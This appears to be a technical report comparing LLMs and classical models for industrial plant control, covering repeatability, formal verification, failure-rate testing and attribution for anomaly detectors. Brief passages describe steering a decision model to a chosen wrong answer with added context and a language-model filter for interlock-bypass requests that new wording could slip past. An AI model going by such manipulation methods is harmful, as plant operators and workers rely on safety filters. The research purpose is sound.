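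The effect on average accuracy can be small. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 on 1,540 questions. The best run had 13 more correct answers than the worst, a difference of 0.84 percentage points. However, average accuracy can stay steady while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these changes matter because a plant acts on individual answers.

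In *Sketch2Simulation* (2026), an LLM described each of several process diagrams five times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. The descriptions varied noticeably for only one diagram, which the researchers attribute to ambiguity in the diagram. Ambiguity could produce near-ties between possible next words, which small differences in rounding between runs then decide, but it can't make a repeatable system vary by itself.

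### Repeatable LLMs and their cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the original routines and 55 seconds with the rewritten ones. Improving one of the rewritten routines cut the time to 42 seconds.

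Two widely used programs for running LLMs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes of this kind. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, by 24 to 36 per cent. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, all 11 slowed and throughput fell by 56 per cent. Their method generates tokens normally, recomputes them in fixed-size blocks and replaces any that differ. With the same 11 requests, its throughput stayed within 3 per cent of normal.

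*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed losses of up to 74 per cent on larger models with vLLM's deterministic mode. It recovered much of the speed by filling every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model generates its replies. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8 per cent more delay on fixed hardware and software, but this is the developers' figure for their own product.

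The existing modes don't always produce repeatable scores. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores bit by bit under different batch sizes and other changes in how the server processed a request. With a small Llama model, three of four repeatable configurations of vLLM and SGLang matched every time. With a small Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the scores need not change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues also built an engine with a machine-checked proof of repeatability, which currently runs on a single GPU. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

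A plant could accept most of these drawbacks more easily than an AI company can. Lost throughput matters to a company with thousands of simultaneous users, but a control-room adviser may receive one question every few minutes. A plant with its own server could even turn off batching, which Gond and colleagues say also makes the output repeatable. The suppliers' premise therefore describes how companies usually run LLMs, but does not hold for every generative model.

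### Classical models that do not repeat

A small frozen model on fixed hardware and software gives the same output every time for the same input, but training it again may produce a different model. Training a neural network usually starts from random parameters and processes the records in random order, so runs with different random seeds can produce networks whose outputs match on ordinary readings but differ on rare ones. Fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce a model, because some GPU operations add numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish, and the order affects rounding.

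Moving a frozen network to other hardware can also change its output. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a matrix multiplication, the basic step in any neural network, gives the same result every time on one GPU but may give a different result on another GPU or software version. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven such multiplications on three types of GPU with standard routines. None gave identical results on all three, although the largest difference was about five millionths of the output's magnitude. Such a difference would not matter in an estimate of scale thickness, and it could switch an alarm on or off only if the value was almost exactly at the threshold. A model that computes its answer in one pass also doesn't amplify the difference as an LLM does.

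Online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting while in use, changes the output much more. Suppose the vessel's scale estimate is ŷ = wx, with w = 0.50 and a reading x of 6, so the estimate is 3.0 mm. A technician then measures 3.6 mm, and the model corrects its weight by the rule

w ← w + 0.01 (y − ŷ) x = 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.6 × 6 = 0.536.

The same reading now gives 3.2 mm. The estimate has improved, but yesterday's tests no longer cover the model.

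A model that keeps learning from corrections gives the same estimate whenever it has the same reading and the same history of corrections, so it is deterministic if that history counts as part of its input. Similarly, Thinking Machines Lab points out that an LLM server is deterministic if its input includes every user's requests. A plant's owner can store and replay the learning model's history, but has no access to the requests of a hosted LLM's other customers. This lack of access is a better argument against hosted LLMs than the claim that generative models are inherently random, and it doesn't apply to an LLM on the plant's own server.

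### Similar inputs and late answers

An LLM in a running plant rarely receives exactly the same input twice, if only because the alarm log contains the time. Cooper and colleagues tested a Llama model whose prompt template inserts the current date. When a set of runs continued into a second day, the new date made the replies diverge for up to 37.6 per cent of the prompts. The replies differed in their tokens, but were not necessarily wrong. Making the LLM repeatable would not have reduced this variation, because the input had changed.

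A small change in input has a limited effect on the output of a simple classical model. If the weight on a temperature reading is 0.5 mm per degree, an error of 0.1 degrees moves the scale estimate by 0.05 mm. A neural network may react more sharply, though engineers can sometimes prove a limit on how much its output will change over a range of inputs.

Generative AI and classical machine learning differ more clearly in response time. Qin and colleagues use a definition of determinism that does not require a system to answer at all. Under load, making outputs repeatable can also increase the delay. At 12 requests per second, Gond and colleagues measured a median response time of 4.6 seconds in SGLang's repeatable mode, and 99 per cent of replies arrived within 28 seconds. In the normal mode, the figures were 2.2 and 13.2 seconds. At 18 requests per second, the 99 per cent figure in the repeatable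 mode rose to 71 seconds, and the remaining 1 per cent of replies could take longer.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), LLM agents controlling two small heaters had a fixed number of rounds to propose and check an action, after which the system applied the best action available. This only partly limits response time, because it caps the number of calls to the LLM but not the duration of each one. A small neural network usually performs the same number of multiplications for every input, so engineers can bound its response time much more easily.

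### A new model under the same name

The supplier of a hosted LLM can replace the model without changing the name the plant's software uses to call it. Engineers who tested an adviser in March may then be relying on a different model in June without knowing it. A repeatable mode doesn't protect against this, because the guarantees from Zhao and colleagues and from Qin and colleagues apply only while the model, number format, hardware and software stay the same.

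Dai and Fan describe a test that can identify which model a supplier is running. They show the model a row of identical items and ask how many there are. Claude Fable 5 usually counted correctly up to 317 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 89. This limit and the wrong answers around it are characteristic of the model. A single measurement can be 20 to 30 per cent off, so a minor update might escape notice. The test also wouldn't show whether the model's advice about the steam valve had changed. The owner could check that by regularly asking the model a fixed set of plant questions with known answers.

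The usual remedy is to keep using the same version of the model. The owner can require the supplier by contract to keep a dated version available and give notice before withdrawing it, or can run a local copy. For exact repeatability, the prompt template, number format, software and GPU type must also stay the same. The supplier may stop running a hosted version long before the control equipment reaches the end of its service life. Keeping the same version also keeps its known faults, so the owner still needs a way to test and install a better one, as with a retrained classical model.

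### Reproducing a fault

The best argument for repeatability is that it makes faults easier to investigate and fix. Suppose the LLM on the steam valve had a 9 per cent chance of answering "close" when it should have answered "open", and did so. An investigator who replays the input once will probably get a different answer. After changing the prompt, the investigator needs 32 replies in a row without "close" to be 95 per cent confident that the chance is now below 9 per cent. For an error with a 0.7 per cent chance, the same test needs about 450 replies. With a repeatable model, one run reproduces the fault and one run confirms the fix for that input. Engineers can still find and fix faults without repeatability, but they need good records and many more tests.

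The main objection is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that returns zeros for every request, which meets their definition perfectly. *JevOut* (2026) reports a less artificial case, in which natural-sounding context was added to questions until a decision model chose a particular wrong answer. When a sample of these inputs was submitted ten more times, most of the wrong answers recurred. Temperature 0 can also hide how close a decision was. If "open" scores 2.00 and "hold" 1.99, the operator sees "open" every time, whereas repeating the question a few times at temperature 1 would probably produce both answers and show that the choice was close.

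### Measuring the effect on safety

Two imaginary controllers show why repeatability alone doesn't predict safety. Both make one decision a minute, get 5 per cent of their decisions wrong, and face situations that each last an hour. Controller A is repeatable and makes the wrong decision every time in 5 per cent of situations. Controller B has a random 5 per cent chance of being wrong at every decision, whatever the situation.

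| What it takes to cause harm | Controller A: share of situations with harm | Controller B: share of situations with harm |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong decision | 5% | 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% |
| Ten wrong decisions in a row | 5% | Almost 0 |

Repeatability is a great advantage if a single wrong action can cause an accident, such as opening a valve while someone is working on the line. In a vessel that heats slowly, a controller that repeats the same error would be more dangerous than one that makes random errors, because the random errors would mostly cancel out.

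An experiment could measure this effect directly by connecting one LLM to a simulated plant and running it through many faults at the same sampling temperature, once with a fixed seed for each fault and once with a new seed for every decision. The model and its sampling probabilities would be the same in both cases, so any difference in how often the plant reached a dangerous state would come from repeatability. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses part of this design. Its agents work with ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request, so any variation between runs comes from the LLM.

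The researchers would then add classical controllers and test whether repeatability still predicts dangerous states once they account for each controller's average error and response time. If it did for both fast and slow processes, the result would directly support the suppliers' criterion. Otherwise, regulators would do better to limit error and response time, and to require repeatability mainly for investigating faults.

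## What can be proved or tested about each kind of model

A limit on a model's error is useful only if engineers can show that the model stays within it. They can do this by formal verification, which covers every input in a stated range, or by testing, which covers only the inputs they try. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a paper by suppliers, supports letting classical models act alone largely because engineers can verify them, so its argument depends on how large a model can get before verification fails.

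### Bounds for a small valve controller

A proof needs a property that can be written as a formula, such as "the steam valve never opens beyond 0.68", where 0 is shut and 1 is fully open. It also needs a range for every input, because few useful properties hold for all conceivable readings. Finally, the model must be simple enough for a program called a verifier to work out everything the model can do within those ranges.

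Suppose a tiny neural network sets the vessel's valve opening y from two scaled readings, x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 0.5 + 0.4h₁ − 0.3h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the network's two neurons. Engineers want to know what the valve can do when x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5. The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

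- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so h₁ lies in [0.1, 0.5].
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies in [0, 0.3].
- y is at least 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 and at most 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.70.

This proves that y stays within [0.45, 0.70] for all of the infinitely many readings in the range. The proven range is wider than the true one, [0.51, 0.67], because the method treats the neurons as independent. An opening of 0.45 would need h₁ = 0.1 and h₂ = 0.3 together, but h₁ is 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.6, and h₂ is 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.8.

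Loose bounds are always correct, but they may not settle whether the network stays within a limit. If the valve must not open beyond 0.75, these bounds prove that it won't. If the limit is 0.68, they can't prove that the valve stays within it, although it does. If the limit is 0.65, a verifier can show that the valve exceeds it by finding a counterexample, such as readings of 0.8 and 0.3, which open the valve to 0.67.

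Verifiers tighten their bounds by branching, which means splitting the problem into cases. Halving the range of x₁ raises the lower bound from 0.45 to 0.48 but leaves the upper bound at 0.70. Splitting on the second neuron works better, because h₂ is zero for some readings and positive for others. Within each case, y is a plain weighted sum of the readings:

| Case | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
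| x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so h₂ = 0 | 0.5 + 0.4(x₁ − x₂) | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, so h₂ is positive | 0.8 + 0.1x₁ − 0.7x₂ | 0.51 to 0.67 |

Together the cases give the exact range, which proves the limit of 0.68. The first neuron needed no split because x₁ − x₂ is positive throughout.

Each neuron that needs a split can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of this work by dropping every case whose bounds already satisfy the property. Exhaustive testing has to run every combination of input values. The earlier valve model with two inputs needed 10,000 runs, but a model with ten inputs of 100 values each would need 10²⁰, or about three million years of testing at a million runs a second.

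### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the latest edition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, the largest with 138 million parameters. A verifier called α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before. The table shows its results on some of the 2025 problems, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

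| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Generate a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
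| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

Verifying small neural networks has become much faster since 2017, when researchers first tried to verify the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. Some properties then took days to check, and some attempts never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a time limit of about two minutes per problem. A network that controls the steam valve from five or ten readings, with a few hundred neurons, would be of similar size.

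How hard a network is to verify depends more on how many of its inputs vary than on how many parameters it has. α,β-CROWN settled every problem on the image generators, the largest of which has 68 million parameters, because only five inputs vary. It left unsettled more than a third of the problems on the much smaller photograph classifiers, though that share somewhat overstates the difficulty because the people who set the problems had removed the easy ones. A network that detects gas leaks in camera images also has many varying inputs, so it resembles the photograph classifiers much more than ACAS Xu.

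Settling a problem may also provide little evidence about whether the model is right. The component-life problems are the closest in the table to plant maintenance. Most of them concern the network's behaviour near one recorded set of readings, for instance whether its estimate stays steady when a few inputs shift by 5 to 40 per cent. A network could pass every such check and still overestimate the life of every component by a year. Similarly, proofs about CIFAR-100 networks show that slightly altering a photograph does not change the label the network gives it, but they do not show that the label is correct.

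Physical laws can supply stronger properties. One set of problems concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid at a given load. Verifiers have to show that power flowing into and out of each node balances, and that lines, generators and voltages stay within their limits, all to within a tolerance. Each problem still covers only small changes around a load that has a workable solution.

Verifiers can give wrong results. On the 200 photograph problems in 2025, a tool called NNV reported verifying 190, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. This may be because NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Rounding also causes disagreements. The organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly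 stricter limit than the plant needs.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claim of proof is harder to check. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output their proofs. This is more pressing now that LLMs can help write verifiers. Two researchers created Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's LLM-based programming tool. An LLM can therefore help to verify classical models, but a plant owner would want independent evidence that the resulting verifier is sound.

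These tools are now available outside research. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the winning verifier from MATLAB, which many control engineers already use.

### A controller together with its plant

Proving that a vessel stays below its pressure limit takes more than a bound on one valve command, because each command changes the readings that lead to the next one. To verify the whole loop, a tool starts with a range of plant states and bounds the commands the network could give. It then uses the plant's equations to bound the states at the next step, and repeats. Any slack in the bounds at one step widens the bounds at the next, so they can grow until they are useless even if the plant is stable.

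*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools attempted 12 control problems of this kind. In one, a car's cruise controller has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. All four tools proved that it does, each in about three seconds of computing or less. A small drone with 12 state variables was harder. One tool proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches its target height, another needed almost an hour and 1,024 cases, and a third proved it only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

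None of the controllers in the 12 problems had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and none of the problems involved a process plant. Slow processes do not necessarily make the proof easier, because slack in the computed bounds builds up with every control step. One of the hardest problems was balancing a pole on a cart for ten seconds with a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 steps. Only one tool succeeded, and it had to shrink the starting ranges to 40 per cent of their original width. A vessel controller that acts once a minute takes almost as many steps, 480, in an eight-hour shift.

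The way engineers train a controller also affects how easily they can verify it. Researchers trained two controllers to steer a robot around an obstacle, one in the usual way on single states and the other on ranges of states. One tool took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. An owner who wants a proof should therefore ask for it before training starts.

A closed-loop proof also depends on how accurately it models the loop. Three tools verified a controller for a single pendulum, assuming that it issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth assumed that the controller acts continuously and found that it violates the requirement. In a real vessel, unmodelled valve friction or a wrong estimate of the heat loss could also invalidate a proof.

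Some verifiers use a certificate, a function that marks out a region of safe states, and prove that the controller never takes the plant out of that region. The proof holds however long the plant runs, and the verifier doesn't have to follow the plant step by step. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN examined 12 certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. It proved six and found counterexamples to the other six.

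Classical models of a useful size can therefore be verified if they have few inputs and the property to be checked is clearly defined. The suppliers' premise holds for a small valve controller and, with more effort, for that controller in a simple control loop. Nobody has shown that it holds for a large camera network or for a learned controller of a whole distillation column.

### Why open text defeats a proof

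An LLM adviser would be hard to verify even if it were small, because its correct behaviour is hard to specify. For example, nobody can write a formula that separates right from wrong answers to an operator who asks why the pressure is rising, in every state of the plant. A narrower rule, such as "never recommend opening the lid while the vessel is under pressure", is easier to state, but a verifier would still need an exact definition of "recommend". The LLM can recommend opening the lid in countless ways, including by quoting a maintenance procedure that contains that step.

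Text inputs have no natural range either, so no interval can cover every way of writing a shift note as 0.6 to 0.8 covers every reading between those values. Adding "not" to "the relief valve is blocked" reverses its meaning, so similar wording does not guarantee similar meaning.

The structure of LLMs adds to the difficulty. They are transformers, networks that repeatedly multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than the weighted sums in the valve example. The competition includes two transformers that classify images. The people who supplied them cut them to two and three layers, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and at that size they were only about 60 per cent accurate. An LLM has billions of parameters and feeds each chosen token back into its input, so a verifier would have to follow a new set of cases for every token.

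Researchers are improving the bounds. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gave tighter intervals than earlier ones, with an advantage that grew with the depth of the network. Better bounds would help with the model's size and structure, but a proof would still lack a property to check and an input range to check it over.

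An owner could restrict the LLM enough to test it on every possible input. Suppose the prompt gives only the on or off state of 20 alarms, and the LLM can only name one of four procedures. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible prompts. If the LLM always gave the same answer to the same prompt and took two seconds per answer, it could answer them all in 24 days, and engineers could review the answers. The owner could then replace the LLM with a table of those answers.

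### Partial proofs for generative models

The image generators in the competition show that it is possible to prove properties of some generative models. Each generator takes five numbers as input, one for the distance to the vehicle and four for the surroundings. The property to be proved is also numerical. A second network estimates the distance from the generated image, and the verifier proves that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. This proves only that the two networks are consistent with each other, so the image could still be incorrect.

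For language, the nearest equivalent is a proof about a small classifier attached to a language model. In safeNLP, a set of 1,080 problems, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the result into one of two classes. One version recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box for 433 of the boxes, and found counterexamples in the other 647.

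A plant could use the same method on a filter that recognises requests to bypass an interlock. The proof would start only after the language model had turned the request into numbers, so a new wording could produce numbers outside the range the proof covers and get past the filter. Some counterexamples the method finds may also be combinations of numbers that no real sentence produces.

For an LLM that adjusts setpoints, Du and Chan replace a firm limit on the error δ with a limit on its probability:

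P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

The chance of an error larger than ε is at most β(ε). Any guarantee about the plant then holds only with a corresponding probability. An owner who wants to claim that the LLM misses the ideal setpoint by more than 5 degrees in at most 1 per cent of cases needs measurements of how often it does.

### Counting tests without a failure

Measurement treats the model as a closed box, so it works equally well for an LLM, a neural network or an operator. Suppose a model fails each demand with probability p. If the demands are independent, the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below p, engineers need enough tests to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

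n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed with no failure | Safety grade with this upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | SIL 1 |
| 0.01 | 299 | SIL 2 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | SIL 3 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | SIL 4 |

If a model fails once during testing, engineers need 473 tests instead of 299 to rule out a failure probability of 0.01. Good models can also miss the target by bad luck. A model that fails on average once in 200 demands, half the 0.01 limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 299 tests without a failure.

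If a real demand occurs once a year, 299 demands take 299 years, so engineers have to create most of them on a simulator or test rig. They also have to restart the count after any change to the model that could affect the result.

### What 39 successes in 39 trials can show

Alhazmi reports that an LLM kept a simulated chemical plant within its limits in all 39 trials. The same formula, solved for p, gives the highest failure probability that this record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

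p = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 7.4 per cent

This result is encouraging, but it can't show that the LLM is more reliable than a human operator, for whom HSE assumes a 10 per cent failure rate. In 24 of the 39 trials, the plant's ordinary controllers also stayed within the limits without help, so the LLM had to prevent a shutdown in only 15. It succeeded in all 15, but with so few trials its failure probability could still be as high as 18 per cent.

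Even 18 per cent is optimistic, because the 15 trials were not independent. Alhazmi used five fault scenarios and ran each three times with different random noise in the measurements. If the LLM can handle a fault once, it will probably handle the same fault again with slightly different noise. If the repeats added no information, as when a fully repeatable model is given exactly the same input, the result would be equivalent to five successes in five trials, which leaves open a failure probability of up to 45 per cent. The right upper limit probably lies between the two figures.

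Alhazmi set the severity of the fault scenarios in advance so that the ordinary controllers failed in every run and a controller designed by experts succeeded in every run. This is a sensible way to compare controllers, because every fault is serious but recoverable. However, the scenarios were not a random sample of real faults, so the results do not show how often the LLM would fail in a plant, where some faults are milder, some are unrecoverable and some are of a kind nobody has simulated.

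More runs of the same scenarios would not fill this gap. Suppose that 80 per cent of a plant's real demands resemble the tested faults, and that extensive testing has put the failure probability for those below 1 per cent. If nobody has tested the other 20 per cent, the overall failure probability could still be as high as

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 20.8 per cent.

The same limit applies to a neural network, but engineers can check which combinations of its numerical inputs the tests covered. They would find it much harder to tell whether the text given to a generative model, such as a new alarm log and shift notes, resembles the text used in testing.

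Running an LLM is a minor expense compared with preparing the tests. Alhazmi's main model cost $2.32 per trial, so 2,995 trials would cost about $7,000. The cheapest model, which also succeeded in all 39 trials, would cost about $210. Writing 2,995 realistic and sufficiently different faults would cost far more, and so would showing that the simulator responds to them as the plant would.

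## Whether an engineer can find out why the model answered as it did

Passing 299 tests shows roughly how rarely a model fails, but it doesn't explain why the model stopped a particular pump. A technician needs that explanation to know which part to repair, and an operator needs it to decide whether to believe an alarm. After an accident, an investigator has to reconstruct what the model received and how it responded. An auditor wants evidence that the model's decisions depend on relevant readings. CISA lists poor explainability among the risks of AI in operational technology because it makes errors harder to diagnose and can lengthen recovery.

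### Models that engineers can read

Some classical models need no separate explanation. Suppose a linear model estimates the scale in the vessel's steam jacket, in millimetres, from three readings:

ŷ = 2.0 − 1.0(f − 3.0) + 0.05(v − 40) + 0.1(d − 20)

Here f is the steam flow, v is the valve opening and d is the temperature difference across the jacket wall. The number subtracted from each reading is that reading's average in normal operation, and 2.0 mm is the estimate when all three readings are at their averages.

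| Sensor | Average | Now | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam flow | 3.0 tonnes an hour | 3.2 | −0.2 mm |
| Valve opening | 40% | 52% | +0.6 mm |
| Temperature difference | 20°C | 36°C | +1.6 mm |

The contributions add up to 2.0 mm, so the estimate is 4.0 mm. The technician can see that most of the increase comes from the temperature difference and would check the thermometers before opening the jacket. If the thermometers overstate the difference by 16 degrees, the correct estimate is 2.4 mm. The contributions alone can't show whether the jacket is dirty or a thermometer is faulty.

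A small decision tree is easy to follow. If it stops a pump whenever the suction pressure is below 0.5 bar and the motor current is below 12 amps, an investigator can compare both readings with the rule.

An exact explanation of a linear model's output can still mislead an engineer about the plant. If steam flow and valve opening always rose together in the training data, many combinations of weights would fit those data equally well, and one of the weights could have the wrong sign. The inputs' contributions would still add up to the model's output, but they would not show what happens when someone changes only the valve opening.

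### Scoring the inputs of a deep network

Nobody can work out why a deep network gave an answer by reading its thousands of weights. Engineers instead use attribution, which scores each sensor's contribution to an output after the network has produced it. Sensors can jointly affect the output, so each score depends on how the attribution method divides their joint effect.

Suppose a network gives an alarm score of 1 when the steam valve is open and the flow is low, which suggests a blockage, and 0 otherwise. Both conditions now hold. Three common ways of sharing out the alarm give different results:

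| Method | Valve | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the alarm and return one reading to normal | 1 | 1 |
| Start from normal and make one reading abnormal | 0 | 0 |
| Average over every order in which the readings could change | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third method calculates Shapley values, which the widely used tool SHAP estimates. All three calculations are correct. An engineer who sees only a list of scores also needs to know which calculation produced it.

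### How often attribution finds the manipulated component

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested attribution on 156 manipulations of known sensors and actuators. Of these, 43 came from the SWaT water-treatment test bed, 24 from WADI, a test bed for water distribution, and 89 from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The simplest method ranks the components by how far each reading differs from the detector's prediction. Earlier researchers had reported that the top few places included the right component in eight of ten SWaT attacks. On the larger set, the ranking at the moment of the alarm was much less accurate:

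| Detector | Manipulated component ranked first | Ranked in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| AR (linear, each signal separately) | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD (statistical, each signal separately) | 18% | 47% |
| LSTM (neural network) | 24% | 66% |
| GRU (neural network) | 30% | 72% |
| CNN (neural network) | 39% | 68% |

The linear detector is the easiest of the five detectors to interpret, but its ranking of signals was the least useful for finding the cause. Fung and colleagues think this is because AR and PASAD do not model the relations between signals. When an attacker changes one reading and the rest of the plant responds, the responding signals look abnormal too.

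At the moment of the alarm, more elaborate attribution methods did no better than ranking signals by prediction error. For the CNN, ranking by prediction error placed the right component 19 per cent of the way down the list on average, compared with 22 per cent for SHAP and 25 per cent for LEMNA, which fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour near one input. On a list of 51 signals, these figures correspond to about tenth, eleventh and thirteenth place.

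Timing caused much of the difficulty. In one SWaT attack, the attacker falsified a chemical sensor's reading, but the error was too small to set off the alarm. The detector responded more than 100 seconds later, when other parts of the plant had reacted and many signals were abnormal. An alarm in the first few seconds is also hard to explain, because most of the detector's data still come from normal operation. When Fung and colleagues applied LEMNA to data that began exactly with the manipulation, its average placing for the CNN improved from 25 to 11 per cent. Operators can't make this correction during an event, because they don't yet know when it began.

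How well the methods did also depended on the type of component, even with the ideal timing. For actuators with a continuous range, such as a valve that can be partly open, LEMNA's average placing for the CNN was 3 per cent and the error ranking's was 31 per cent, where lower is better. For actuators that are only on or off, both did poorly, at 29 and 33 per cent. A weighted average of three methods did better than any of them alone.

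These results make attribution more promising for investigators than for operators. An investigator can search the stored data for the start of the event and apply several attribution methods to the data around that point. LEMNA was also about as accurate on manipulations the detector had missed as on those it had caught.

### Later methods tested on SWaT

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, trace part of the problem to how SHAP measures a sensor's influence, which is by replacing readings with values from other periods of normal operation. This can create a state that the plant never reaches, such as full flow through a closed valve, and an engineer can learn little about the real state from how the detector reacts to an impossible one.

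Their method takes replacement values only from the three normal periods that most resemble the current state of the other sensors. If the alarm score is 10 and the three replacements for a flow reading lower it to 4, 5 and 3, the flow sensor's score is the average drop:

(6 + 5 + 7) / 3 = 6

Mishra and colleagues compared this method with standard SHAP and with *ShaTS* (2025), a version of Shapley attribution designed to preserve the order of events in time. The table below shows the average share of manipulated components in SWaT that each method ranked near the top. The first row is the share expected from picking at random among the 51 signals.

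| Method | In the top three | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.9% | 19.6% |
| Standard SHAP | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| ShaTS | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 53.7% | 69.4% |

Standard SHAP was no better than chance on this test. The new method was far better, but its top three left out 46 per cent of the manipulated components on average. The detector was much more accurate than any explanation of it. It recognised 90 per cent of the abnormal data, and 95 per cent of what it flagged was abnormal. With four other detectors, the new method's top-three figure ranged from 42.5 to 56.4 per cent.

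Mishra and colleagues also worked with the engineering company Paul Wurth, which employs one of them, to apply their method to an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They report that the method consistently identified the sensors whose data they had altered and that its results agreed well with experts' knowledge of past failures. The experts' assessment was qualitative, so it gives no hit rate to compare with the one for SWaT.

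Other researchers model the relations between components directly. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that SHAP, LEMNA and a similar tool, LIME, are impractical for large water systems because they score individual signals and neglect how sensors and actuators interact. Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *From Graphs to Gradients*, give every state of the plant a number that they call its energy:

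E(x) = Σᵢ φᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum covers single readings, and the second covers linked pairs. A closed valve and full flow may each be normal, but the pair has high energy because they don't normally occur together. The method scores each component by how much the energy changes when that component changes.

Evangelatos and colleagues report that their method identified nearly every root cause on SWaT, while competing approaches identified almost none. Their main comparison is with GNNExplainer, which explains the predictions of a trained network and was not designed to find faults in a plant. Finding out whether the method also outperforms the one from Mishra and colleagues would require running both on the same attacks with the same scoring.

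All these tests also depend on knowing which component someone manipulated. A fault caused by ordinary wear may have no single source, as when a dirty filter and an ageing pump together reduce the flow. A method that does well on deliberate manipulations may be less useful for such faults.

### Explained alarms and the people who use them

Researchers at the University of Bristol added explanations to two anomaly detectors for SWaT. Between them, the detectors flagged 40 of the 41 attacks, according to *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* in Communications of the ACM. The researchers used SHAP, LIME and other attribution methods to analyse each alarm. The university says one reason for the work is that people who act on an AI's recommendation are accountable for the decision, so they should know why the AI made that recommendation.

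The figure of 40 out of 41 is a detection rate and would be the same without the explanations. An outside expert told Communications of the ACM that explainable AI sets aside unrelated signals and highlights the crucial ones. The results from Fung and colleagues, who had tested three of the four methods that the Bristol researchers used, give reason to doubt this.

An attribution also does little to help a technician decide whether an alarm is real. Kimmo Kaski and his co-authors (2026) write that poor explainability, frequent false alarms and drift often keep learned detectors out of industrial control systems, and explanations address only the first of these problems. A ranking always puts some sensor at the top, even when nothing is wrong. The technician may discover that the alarm is false by checking that sensor, but the check takes about as long as it would for a real fault.

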